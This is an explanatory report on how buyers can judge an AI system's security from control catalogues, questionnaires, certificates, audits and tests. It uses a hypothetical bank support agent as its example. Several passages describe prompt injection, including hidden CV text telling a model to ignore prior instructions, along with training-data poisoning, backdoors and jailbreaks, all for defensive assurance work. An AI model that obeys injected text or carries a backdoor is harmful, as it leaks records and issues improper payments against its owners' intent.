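# How to Establish That an AI System Is Secure: Control Objectives, Questionnaires, Registries, Audits, Tests and Maturity Models

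## What it means to show that an AI system is secure

An AI system is secure to the extent that it does what its owner intends and keeps private information private, even when someone tries to make it do otherwise. Showing others that a system is secure is a separate task from securing it. Buyers, insurers and regulators can seldom see much of how an AI system works, so they rely on documents such as lists of safeguards, completed questionnaires, entries in public registries, certificates, test results and maturity scores. The field of producing and reading these documents is called security assurance. It developed around ordinary software and company networks, and security organisations are now adapting it to AI.

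The rest of this report uses one invented example. A bank wants to buy a customer-support agent, meaning a program in which a language model reads a customer's message, decides what to do, calls other software to do it, and checks the result before choosing the next step. A small vendor builds the agent. Another company owns the model, runs it on its own servers (a "hosted" model) and sells the vendor access. The agent can look up customer records, search the bank's help pages and past correspondence, and issue refunds of up to £200 each without staff approval. The bank's head of security has to decide whether this system is safe enough to approve.

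### Claims, evidence and time

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated claim about a system or organisation is true. The *Security Assurance* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary collects six definitions from different publications. Most concern confidence in a system's safeguards as a whole. The most useful one ties assurance to a particular claim, which may be about the past or the future.

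A claim has to be specific enough that it could be proved false. "A customer cannot get the agent to reveal another customer's records" meets this standard because one successful attempt would refute it, but "The support agent is secure" is too vague. Evidence is anything that bears on whether the claim is true, such as a log of attempts to get at other customers' records or the settings of the records database. An assurance artifact is a document or record offered to support a claim, and artifacts vary widely in how much evidence they contain. For example, if the vendor ticks "yes" two hundred times on a questionnaire, the bank has an artifact that consists of two hundred more claims.

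Many of these claims concern controls. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that is in place. A control objective is a statement of what a safeguard must achieve. For example, "No refund above the limit goes out without human approval" is an objective, and the check in the payment software that rejects a £201 refund is a control.

The age of the evidence also matters. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines verification as confirming that a claim about past events or existing results is truthful, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The bank is asking about next year, but nearly everything the vendor can provide is about last year, so the bank has to extrapolate however good the paperwork is.

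### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. The first party is the organisation that provides it, here the vendor. The second party has an interest in it as a user, here the bank. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. If the vendor hires an outside consultant to run its internal audit and directs the work, the assessment is still first-party because the vendor controls it.

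*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Under this definition, an assessor from another department of the same company might qualify, which the ISO/IEC definition rules out. So when a system is described as "independently assessed", it is worth asking who could have told the assessor what to do.

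Kim and colleagues note that third parties have fewer conflicts of interest but may lack access to critical data and information. The vendor knows the most about its agent but also has the strongest motive to describe it favorably, while an outsider may never see the system prompt or the training data.

Kim and colleagues also separate process (how people designed, built and deployed the system) from outcome (what the system does). They want assessors to examine both, since each gives an incomplete signal. A vendor can review every code change carefully and still ship an agent that leaks records, or pass this month's tests with almost no process. So far, they have tried the framework on two systems and interviewed six experts. They state that the framework does not establish that good process causes good outcomes. They treat this as a widely accepted premise that would need long-term studies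 across many fields to confirm. A buyer who relies on a certificate of good management is relying on the same premise.

### What an attacker can go after

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems classifies attacks on generative AI by the attacker's aim and by what they control. The aim may be to stop the system working, make it misbehave, extract private information or get round restrictions on its use. What the attacker controls depends on which parts of the system they can reach, and the bank's agent has at least six parts that would be useful to an attacker.

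A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. An intruder who copies the file containing them has the model. Attackers can also try to recover a model without breaking in, by sending it many chosen queries and working backwards from the answers, which is called a model extraction attack. NIST cites results showing that an exact copy is impossible to recover this way, and that recovering even an equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in general. But partial theft is practical, and researchers have used queries alone to recover the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models. The harm to the bank is indirect because it doesn't own the weights, but an attacker who knows more about a model can mount stronger attacks on it.

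Attackers can also poison the training data. Developers collect much of it from the public web, and some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses for others to download. An attacker can buy domains on the list and replace their content. A relatively small share of bad data can be enough to plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour when a particular word or phrase appears in a message. A support agent with a backdoor might pass every test the bank runs because no tester types the phrase. Ready-made models carry a similar risk. NIST describes backdoors that survived both further training by the customer and additional safety training.

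The application is the code and standing instructions that the vendor wraps around the model. The simplest attack is for a customer to tell the agent to disregard its instructions and treat the customer as a bank manager. This is prompt injection, which is text placed in an AI system's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. NIST calls it direct when the attacker is the user. Careless handling of the model's output creates another vulnerability. If the application runs whatever the model writes as a database command, a customer who can influence the model's output can affect what the database does.

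Attackers who never use a system can still reach it through the documents it retrieves. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well do it. Security people call this indirect prompt injection. In the bank's case, the hidden text could sit in a complaint letter that the agent later retrieves while helping another customer, who may be the one harmed. NIST mentions work in which a single poisoned document in a system's knowledge base was enough to achieve several different attacker goals.

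Tools are the functions that the agent can call, and a successful injection causes losses through them. In NIST's example, an attacker induces an email assistant to forward private messages to the attacker's own inbox. The bank's agent has a refund function and a records lookup. David C's rule is to estimate the damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools. A limit of £200 per refund can still allow large losses if the agent can issue many refunds in an hour, and a lookup that works for any customer is worse.

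That leaves software dependencies, the libraries and plug-ins that the vendor did not write, which are as much a problem for AI systems as for other software. For example, the agent might use an open-source library to open PDF attachments. If somebody slips malicious code into an update, that code runs with the agent's access to bank systems, and the model plays no part in it.

### Why ordinary software assurance is not enough

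Ordinary methods handle that last attack reasonably well and cover much of the rest of the agent's code, but they work less well on the model.

An auditor can check a conventional refund program by finding the line of code that compares the amount with the limit. A language model's behaviour comes from training instead, and nobody can confirm by reading its weights that it will refuse a clever request. NIST noted in 2025 that many machine-learning tasks have no theoretically secure algorithms, which leaves the design of defences ad hoc and fallible. Formal methods, the mathematical proofs that engineers use in avionics and cryptography, would need more research before they could handle models of the current size.

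David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of the form as a command. The attack is now rare on websites, though only after a decade of breaches. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they have no internal distinction between instructions and data; they only predict what text comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to its instructions or by marking outside text as untrusted, but neither measure builds that distinction into the model. David C expects that prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection mostly has, and recommends suspicion of any product that promises to "stop"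 it.

A tester can try the unusual values in a date field, but an AI support agent accepts anything a person can write, so a test covers only a sample of the possible inputs. Blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions" achieves little because an attacker can keep rewording it. NIST lists attacks that get past safety training with Morse code, Pig Latin or translation into a less common language. It also warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, more resources or better luck could find.

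AI systems also change often. The company that hosts the model may replace it with a newer version, and the vendor may rewrite the instructions around it, so results from a test in March may not apply to the system in use in June. Even an unchanged system can become less secure if somebody invents a new attack. NIST therefore treats an evaluation as a measurement at one moment and recommends continued evaluation after release.

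Assurance is still possible, but the claims worth making are different. David C advises relying mainly on safeguards outside the model, in ordinary code that limits what the system can do. An auditor can read a daily refund ceiling in the bank's payment software and a tester can try to exceed it, and the ceiling holds even when the model has been tricked. David C also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken strictly, the rule would stop the bank's agent from issuing refunds at all, since customers can't grant themselves refunds. By letting the agent issue them, the bank is choosing to accept some risk, and it most needs evidence of how large the loss could get.

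### The documents on offer

These are the main kinds of artifact that a buyer will meet:

- A list of control objectives sets out what safeguards must achieve.
- A self-assessment questionnaire is a fixed set of questions that a supplier answers about its own controls.
- A public registry is a published list of systems or suppliers with the assessments they have submitted or passed.
- A certificate is a certification body's statement that a management system or product meets a standard (ISO writes many such standards but issues no certificates itself).
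- An attestation report is an independent accountant's written opinion on a company's controls, such as a SOC 2 report.
- A test report records what testers tried against a system and how often it worked, commonly as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal.
- An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software from which an AI system is built.
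- A maturity model is a scale of levels describing how developed an organisation's practices are.
- An assurance case is a written argument that links a top claim to sub-claims, and each sub-claim to evidence.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes an example of four of these, which makes them easy to compare. It is a not-for-profit body that writes security guidance, runs training and keeps an assurance programme for cloud and AI services. When it announced its formation, the Cloud Security Alliance (2009) gave its mission as promoting good practice for security assurance in cloud computing. Its AI work came later, and in 2026 it launched a separate charitable foundation, CSAI, for AI security and safety. Its members include businesses that buy cloud and AI services as well as the companies that sell them, so sellers belong to the body that writes the criteria for assessing their own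 products.

The Cloud Security Alliance's list of control objectives is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a version with 247 objectives. The matching questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, has 320 questions. STAR for AI consists of a public registry and two levels of assurance. A supplier reaches Level 1 by submitting its own AI-CAIQ answers, while Level 2 also requires third-party assurance (Cloud Security Alliance, *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*). The fourth artifact, the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM), came out in May 2026 and assesses the maturity of a whole security programme.

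The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) also names each company's role in the bank's story. The bank is the AI customer, the vendor is the application provider, the company that trains the model is the model provider, and the company that rents out the servers is the cloud service provider. Each is responsible for different safeguards, so the bank could get perfect answers from the model provider and still not know whether the vendor has capped the refund function.

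According to the Cloud Security Alliance's page for its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), the model does not assess whether a particular AI project is secure. The page refers readers with that question to the AICM, which sets out the controls that ought to exist, and the AI-CAIQ, which records the controls a supplier reports having. None of the four tests a running system, so the bank will have to get such a test elsewhere.

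## State the security question before asking for evidence

If the bank's head of security asked the vendor whether the support agent is secure, the vendor would probably reply "yes" and attach a certificate. Even if the certificate is genuine, the bank would not know whether one customer can get the agent to reveal another customer's records. The question is so broad that the vendor could answer it with whatever document it already had.

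"Is it secure?" covers at least seven narrower questions. For each one, the table lists the artifact that comes closest to answering it and a question that buyers may wrongly use that artifact to answer.

| What the bank wants to know | Where to look | What the artifact does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| What safeguards should be in place? | A list of control objectives, such as the AICM | Does this vendor have them? |
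| What does the vendor say is in place? | A completed questionnaire, such as the AI-CAIQ | Do those safeguards exist and work? |
| Has an outsider checked? | A certificate, or a registry entry that leads to one | Does the product resist attack? |
| Did the safeguards work over time? | A SOC 2 Type 2 report | Will they stop next year's attacks? |
| Does the system resist attack? | A test report with attack success rates | Does the vendor manage security well? |
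| Is the running version the assessed one? | An AI bill of materials, compared with the scope of the test report | Are the components safe? |
| Can the organisation keep the system secure? | A maturity assessment, such as the AISMM | Is this particular agent secure? |

*Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes an imagined buyer of an AI assistant who makes the mistake in the third row. The vendor supplies its compliance certificates, and the buyer's security team tries some queries and finds no problems. Weeks later, in a casual conversation, an employee gets the assistant to reveal its whole system prompt, the standing instructions it runs on. The team knew only that the vendor was compliant and that the assistant behaved well when nobody was trying to make it misbehave.

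A list of control objectives is the easiest artifact to read too much into, because it doesn't describe any vendor. The AICM, for example, has 247 objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). A vendor that advertises itself as "aligned with the AICM" hasn't made a claim the bank can check, so the bank should ask which objectives the vendor meets and how.

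For the last row, the natural organisation to score is the bank, because the AISMM covers how an enterprise's security programme protects that enterprise's own use of AI. The bank would have to find out separately whether the vendor can keep its side secure.

### Object, speaker and date

The rows differ partly in the object assessed. *Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes governance audits of the company that builds a model, model audits of the model itself, and application audits of products built on it. All three are needed because each company controls different risks. The model's developer, for example, is best placed to deal with badly sourced training data.

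The bank also needs to consider its own deployment. The vendor's product might keep customers' records separate in a demonstration but leak them at the bank if the bank connects it to a records database with the wrong permissions.

Microsoft's certificate for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows one of these boundaries. The standard behind it, ISO/IEC 42001, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI work. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says customers can use the certificate in their own compliance assessments but must hire an assessor to evaluate their own controls and implementation of Copilot. The scope can also change from year to year. Microsoft's overview lists two services, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the latest recertification added a third, Copilot Studio.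 A customer who depends on Copilot Studio should therefore read the scope statement on the current certificate.

People mistook certification of a company for certification of its products long before AI. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, has considered whether a tin of tomatoes may carry a reference to the producer's certified management system. Its *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* concludes that the certification mark may not go on the packaging, though the standard is less clear about a written statement. A shopper who saw the mark there might think somebody had tested the tomatoes. A certification logo beside a product on a vendor's website can mislead a buyer in the same way.

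It also matters who vouches for the content. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes how a supplier can add to its Level 1 self-assessment by putting its questionnaire answers through an automated check to earn a "Valid-AI-ted" badge. Even with the badge, the supplier is still vouching for itself. But the answers can also come from the customer, since the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025) says organisations can use the AI-CAIQ to assess themselves or to evaluate a supplier. In a spreadsheet, a supplier's 320 answers about itself look much like 320 answers that the bank's own assessor wrote after a week of checking.

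A written statement on health-plan cybersecurity published by the US Department of Labor (2022) lists the parts of a SOC 2 Type 2 report. They include an assertion by the company's managers that their description of the system is fair, and an auditor's opinion on the system and its controls.

Outside assessors also differ in how much they can see. *Auditing large language models* uses a scale of access that runs from public information about how the developer built the system, through direct access to the model, to everything the developer can see. An "independent assessment" could involve any of these levels, so the bank should ask which one the assessor had.

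Dates matter most for claims about whether safeguards worked. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a guide from an audit firm, explains that a Type 2 report assesses whether controls worked throughout a period, commonly 12 months, while a Type 1 report does not assess whether they worked in operation. If somebody at the vendor switched off the refund check every weekend to clear a backlog, a Type 2 auditor would have some chance of noticing, and a Type 1 auditor would have very little. Neither report covers a model that the hosting company installs after the audit.

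### Process and outcome

Kim and colleagues took their distinction between process and outcome from Mökander's (2023) review of the field, *Auditing of AI*. Mökander separates process-oriented audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's properties and capabilities.

A technology-oriented auditor can often work without the provider's permission, by sending the system many inputs and studying the outputs. A process-oriented auditor needs access to the organisation, but can find out what the outputs don't reveal, such as that a system misbehaves because its developer tested it badly. Mökander complains that researchers in the two camps seldom talk to each other and wants auditors to combine the methods.

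Kim and colleagues do this by grading each part of a system's life twice, once for process and once for outcome. For example, when they assess whether a system suits the organisation, the process grade depends on whether the team studied how people do the task today. The outcome grade depends on whether the system fits the organisation's work and improves on what was there before. A team could study the task carefully and still build something worse than the existing method.

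The word "audit" doesn't tell a buyer which kind of assessment took place. Mökander uses it for both kinds, while Kim and colleagues reserve it for work on outcomes and call the combination "assurance". Audits also differ in what the auditor compares the system with. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) sorts them into legal, ethical and technical audits. The bank's agent could pass a legal audit of how it handles personal data even if no one had tried a prompt injection on it.

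Copilot shows that a product can have a critical security flaw even when its maker's processes pass an audit. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced the first certificate in March 2025. Help Net Security reports that in the 2026 recertification, an independent auditor recorded no failures to meet the standard and suggested no improvements. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that could have let an attacker steal a user's emails and files after a single click (The Next Web, *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*). Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it, and says it has no evidence that anyone misused it.

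I don't think the auditor necessarily made a mistake here.

The auditor was assessing the management system, in areas such as governance, risk assessment and supplier management. Part of that system's purpose is to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. But another data-theft flaw in Copilot had come to light in 2025, and the next audit still produced no findings. Evidently a product can have such flaws and still get a clean result on this standard. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the standard as showing that "the management system exists".

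*Auditing large language models* argued in 2023 that compliance audits alone were unlikely to provide adequate assurance for language models, partly because standards had yet to emerge and partly because people use the same model for so many purposes that no single sector's rules fit it. The first reason has weakened, but the second still holds. Drawing on older fields, Mökander also warns that safety audits can turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security, which can make accidents more likely.

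### How much a document should change the bank's mind

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance arguments, gives a test for the strength of evidence. The evidence has to fit the claim better than it fits the opposite claim, because weak evidence may fit both equally well.

The likelihood ratio measures how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, or P(e | c) / P(e | not c) for evidence e and claim c. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not help decide whether the claim is true. Multiplying the bank's prior odds on the claim by the ratio gives the odds it should assign after seeing the evidence.

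Call a vendor "sound" if a customer cannot get its agent to reveal another customer's records. Suppose that 100 of 200 vendors are sound, so the bank starts with a 50% belief that any one of them is. If 95 of the sound vendors and 80 of the unsound ones hold a certain certificate, then 95 of the 175 certificate holders are sound, and the certificate raises the bank's belief in a vendor only from 50% to 54%. If 90 of the sound vendors and 10 of the unsound ones would pass a demanding attack test, then 90 of the 100 that pass are sound, and a pass raises the bank's belief from 50% to 90%.

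All the numbers here are invented, but they make it easy to compare other cases:

| What the bank learns | Sound vendors | Unsound vendors | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor holds the certificate | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| The vendor lacks the certificate | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| The agent passes a demanding test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| The agent fails the demanding test | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
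| The agent passes an easy test | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 56% |
| The vendor reports the best of five demanding tests, a pass | almost 100% | 41% | 2.4 | 71% |

On these numbers, a missing certificate is much more informative than a certificate, so certificates are a reasonable way to shorten a list of vendors. However, a small new company may lack one only because it couldn't afford the audit.

Tests also vary widely in how strong their evidence is. An easy test that most unsound agents pass is little better than the certificate. A demanding test is weak evidence if the vendor can keep retaking it. An unsound agent with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts, so the bank needs to know how many times the vendor ran the test as well as the result it sent.

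The result also depends on the bank's initial belief. If that had been only 20%, because similar agents had a bad record, the certificate would have raised it to 23% and the demanding test to 69%.

The certificate looks weak partly because of the claim. Suppose instead that the claim is "the vendor reviews the risks of its AI systems regularly", and that 90% of vendors who do so hold the certificate, against 15% of those who don't. The same certificate would now raise a 50% belief in the claim to 86%. The strength of a document as evidence depends on the claim, which is the practical reason for settling the question before asking for the evidence.

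In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testers need a way of judging whether each result is correct. The evidence that their way of judging works comes from the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed a little. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence a weight of zero, because it has no bearing on the requirements that changed. The bank should treat a test of last year's agent in a similar way. The results may still count for the parts that stayed the same, if the vendor can show which parts those are.

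I. J. Good measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On that scale, the demanding test has about 13 times the weight of the certificate. Thirteen such certificates would match the test only if they were independent, and certificates based on the same records are not.

The bank will never know the real percentages. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning numbers, and think rough judgements such as "low", "medium" and "high" bring much of the benefit. For most documents it is enough to ask whether a vendor with a leaky agent could easily have produced the same one. A completed questionnaire usually fails this test, since a careless vendor can tick "yes" as easily as a careful one. Similarly, the Cloud Security Alliance chose the AISMM's indicators because they distinguish one maturity level from another. It adds that meeting an indicator makes a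 level likely but does not prove it.

### The bank's questions, in order of harm

The bank can't be nearly certain about everything. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) estimated confidence in a small part of an argument that an AI system would not add to the risk of cyberattacks. That part had seven components that all had to hold, so being 95% confident in the whole required being about 99.3% confident in each. They note that the result depends on the structure of the argument, and that several different lines of support for one claim might do better. Still, the bank has seven questions of its own and is unlikely to reach 99.3% on any of them, so it should put most of its effort where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

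1. Can a customer, or text hidden in a letter, get the agent to reveal someone else's records or issue improper refunds? The bank can't take back records that have leaked, and the people harmed may be customers who never used the agent.
2. Is the running version the one that the testers attacked? If it isn't, the bank may be relying on results for a system that no longer exists, without knowing it.
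3. Did the safeguards outside the model work all year? With no cap on the number of refunds, an attacker who obtained one £200 refund a minute would take £576,000 in a 48-hour weekend.
4. Can the vendor and the bank keep the system secure? A wrong answer does its harm more slowly, as new attacks appear and nobody responds, and the bank has some time to notice and disconnect the agent.
5. Has an outsider checked the vendor's practices? If the bank is wrong about this, it will trust the vendor's other statements more than it should.
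6. What does the vendor say is in place? A false answer does little harm if the bank asks for evidence on the points that matter, and a lot if it doesn't.
7. What should be in place? A published list with a gap in it is a minor problem for a bank that has already thought about its records and refunds.

This ranking is a judgement about one agent. A leak of records would not be on the list for an agent that could only recite branch opening hours. The questions are ranked by harm, but the bank starts with the lowest-ranked one because it needs to decide what should be in place before it can judge the vendor's answers.

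## Choose the control objectives

If the bank's head of security wrote the list of required safeguards from scratch, it would probably cover refunds and customer records well but miss less obvious risks, such as caching. Many AI applications keep temporary copies of earlier answers, called a cache, so that they can reply faster. If the agent reuses a cached answer containing one customer's balance to reply to someone else, the bank has leaked a record without being attacked.

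Objective AIS-14 in the AICM covers caches. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to check that an application keeps each user's stored content separate. The best reason to start from a published catalogue is to catch objectives like this one that the bank might otherwise miss. Turning the catalogue's entries into requirements that the bank can check takes more work.

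### How the catalogue is built

The AICM is a spreadsheet with one row per objective. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has four more objectives than version 1.0. According to Bregkou, the AICM contains all of the Cloud Security Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so much of it covers things any cloud company needs, such as secure datacentres, encryption keys and staff laptops. The Model Security domain, which covers protecting the models themselves, has only 13 objectives, though other domains also contain some that are specific to AI.

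Each row has a code made from its domain and a number, so AIS-11 is the eleventh objective under Application and Interface Security. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) describes the five groups of columns that follow the title and specification.

| Columns | Possible entries | How the bank might use them |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | AI-specific, AI and cloud, cloud only | Leave the cloud-only rows to its existing cloud review |
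| Ownership | The roles responsible, alone or together | Decide whom to ask |
| Architecture | Physical, network, compute, storage, application, data | Find the rows that affect its records database |
| Lifecycle | Preparation, development, evaluation, deployment, delivery, retirement | Find what still needs checking after launch |
| Threat | Nine categories, including data poisoning, model theft and sensitive data disclosure | Start with the harms it ranked highest |

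Prompt injection, the attack that worries the bank most, is not one of the nine categories in the spreadsheet's threat columns. Somebody filtering for it would have to look under related categories such as "model manipulation" and "insecure apps/plugins".

The spreadsheet comes with implementation guidelines for people putting safeguards in place and auditing guidelines for people checking them. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate versions for different roles, so the vendor and the bank read different instructions for the same objective.

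### One objective, from specification to audit

AIS-11 is the obvious control for the bank to consider. Its full specification is "Establish security boundaries for agents." Almost any vendor could claim to meet that. Even an instruction in the system prompt never to refund more than £200 is a kind of boundary, although a prompt injection could get round it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is more specific and lists eight steps for AIS-11. An organisation should define boundaries for each agent according to its role, the sensitivity of the data and the environment it runs in, and put controls on inputs, outputs, access and execution. It should apply the same rules in testing as in live use, document who owns each control, and try to break the boundaries with penetration tests, in which hired testers attack the system. The other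 steps are protections for each environment, regular reviews and, where appropriate, decoys that reveal an intruder early.

That advice is sensible, but the steps for customers repeat the shared text for all companies almost word for word, so the bank can't tell from them which of the eight jobs are its own.

The auditing guidelines for application providers, the vendor's role, have six steps. The table applies them to the support agent.

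| What the auditor checks | In the bank's case | What the auditor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor has documented and approved the agent's roles, actions and software connections | A list showing the records lookup, the document search and the refund function | Whether a lookup that works for any customer should be on the list |
| Technical measures enforce the boundaries | A filter between the agent and the payment software | Whether a limit per refund is enough without a daily total |
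| Prompt hardening and input validation make the agent harder to misuse | Checks on customers' messages | How many attacks may still succeed |
| Logs reveal unauthorised actions, and violations lead to an investigation | A record of every lookup and refund | What counts as unauthorised when a tricked agent uses a tool it is allowed to use |
| Users can override the agent or confirm its actions in sensitive domains | A confirmation step before a refund | Whether a £150 refund is sensitive, and who confirms it |
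| The vendor uses what it learns from monitoring to update the boundaries | A lower limit after an incident | How soon the change should come |

The guidelines usefully turn five words into documents and settings that an auditor can request. But a vendor could complete the paperwork for the first check by documenting and approving a records lookup that works for any customer. Similarly, the confirmation step adds no protection if the person confirming a refund is the customer who tricked the agent.

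None of the six steps expressly requires the results of test attacks on the agent, although the implementation guidelines recommend such tests. Other objectives do require them. For AIS-09 and AIS-10, which cover checking inputs and outputs, the auditor should look at reports from red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. AIS-13, which covers running an agent's tools in isolated environments, requires evidence of penetration tests.

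AIS-13 also has much more thorough audit steps than AIS-11. The auditor obtains an inventory of every tool and plug-in, compares it with other records such as architecture diagrams to find missing entries, sorts the tools by risk and inspects a sample. The bank could ask its auditor to use the same method for AIS-11. This could help find, for example, an old administrative tool that the vendor had left connected to the agent and forgotten to list.

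The introduction to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to apply professional judgement and adapt their procedures because the technology is changing quickly. That's reasonable, but two competent auditors could then reach different conclusions about the same agent, so the bank should ask for the auditor's reasoning as well as the result.

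AIS-15 requires mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from the system's own instructions, but according to David C, language models do not make this distinction. The implementation guidelines suggest measures such as putting marker text around user input and labelling data, but a vendor could adopt all of them and still not meet the specification as written. If a vendor answers AIS-15 with a plain "yes", the bank should ask what happens when the measures fail.

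### Dividing the work between the companies

Bregkou describes four steps for using the AICM: scope the systems to protect, select the objectives that apply, implement the controls, and assess them. Selection depends mostly on a company's role, and roles don't always match companies one to one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) includes a fifth role, the orchestrated service provider, which supplies the layer that connects and governs models. The bank's vendor is an application provider and probably fills this role too, because it wrote the program that chooses the agent's next step. The model company runs the model on its own servers, so it also does part of the cloud provider's job.

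All these companies have some responsibility for AIS-11. For the model provider, an auditor checks whether the model supports agent-like behaviour, what its built-in guardrails do, and whether the documentation states the model's limits. The auditor also checks that the provider monitors for misuse and improves the guardrails in response. These checks don't cover refunds, because the provider has no reason to know that the bank offers them. In this example the bank doesn't buy directly from the model provider, so it needs the vendor to pass on the provider's documentation.

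The customer's part of AIS-11 fits the bank badly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) have five steps, which cover:

- an acceptable-use policy for agents
- training for employees
- approval of agent tools after a risk assessment
- monitoring of internal use
- a requirement that vendors document their agents' features and controls

Four of these five steps suit a company whose own staff use agents. The bank's agent talks to the public, and an attacker will not be bound by the staff policy. The bank's most important job under AIS-11 is to restrict what the agent's account can do in the records database and the payment software, but none of the five steps covers this. AIS-02 does include a check that customers grant only the access that is needed, but a bank that read only AIS-11 would miss it.

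The two sets of guidelines can also conflict over who does what. For AIS-10, on output validation, the shared implementation guidelines apply to providers and generally exclude customers, who are told to evaluate the provider's checks. But the auditing guidelines for customers call for them to have their own output checks and red-team them regularly. For an agent with access to money and customer records, the bank should follow the stricter auditing guidelines.

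The AICM is one of several attempts to divide the work. An article from RSA Conference, a security-industry event, assigns the integrity of training data to the model provider, and prompt filtering and input validation to the application provider. It has the infrastructure team harden the deployment and the orchestrator apply guardrails while the system runs. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, is another framework for identifying who is accountable for what. If the bank and the vendor assume different divisions, each may think the other is handling a safeguard. The contract should therefore name the company responsible for each requirement that matters.

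The most important requirements for the support agent might look like this. The owners are judgements made for this example and do not come from the spreadsheet.

| The bank's requirement | Related objectives | Who has to make it true | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup returns only the logged-in customer's records | AIS-02, AIS-11 | The bank through database permissions, the vendor by passing on the customer's identity | One lookup of another customer's record |
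| Refunds over £200 need staff approval, and all refunds stop at a daily total | AIS-11 | The bank, in its payment software | One refund that gets past either limit |
| Stored answers never reach a different customer | AIS-14 | The vendor, and the model company for its own caches | One customer receiving another's stored answer |
| Text in a retrieved document cannot trigger a refund or a lookup | AIS-09, AIS-15 | The vendor and the model company | One planted letter that works |
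| The bank hears about a new model or new instructions before they go live | AIS-04, AIS-05 | The model company tells the vendor, and the vendor tells the bank | A change that the bank discovers by itself |

Each requirement is specific enough that a system could clearly fail it, unlike "establish security boundaries for agents". Nobody can honestly promise to meet the requirement about retrieved documents, but the bank should still include it because the vendor's answer will be informative. The database permissions and refund limits are there to reduce the damage when that requirement isn't met.

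### Weighing objectives

A percentage score gives every objective equal weight, so the boundary around an agent (AIS-11) counts the same as a policy on reviewing policies. A vendor that met every objective except AIS-11 would score 246 out of 247, or 99.6%, even though its agent might give any customer's records to anyone who words the request cleverly.

Some objectives consist largely of paperwork. A&A-01 and AIS-01, for example, require an organisation to write, approve and maintain policies and procedures, and to review them at least once a year. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense left such items out when it mapped the older Cloud Controls Matrix to known attack techniques because, according to its page *The CSA CCM Mapping Scope*, it was interested in technical and operational safeguards. Policies still matter to the bank's question about whether the vendor can keep the system secure,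 but they have little bearing on whether an attack succeeds today, and a vendor can raise its score by writing more of them.

The bank would do better to identify the few objectives whose failure would stop the purchase and demand evidence on those. It can accept the vendor's word on much of the rest. A gap in the vendor's laptop policy might justify a follow-up question, but a missing limit on the records lookup should stop the purchase until the vendor and the bank have fixed it.

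Using "control" and "control objective" interchangeably makes the counts more misleading. Bregkou calls the same rows "247 control objectives" in one place and "247 controls" in another. A vendor that says it "uses the AICM's 247 controls" sounds as if it has 247 safeguards running, but it may only have downloaded the spreadsheet, which is free.

### What the mapping counts measure

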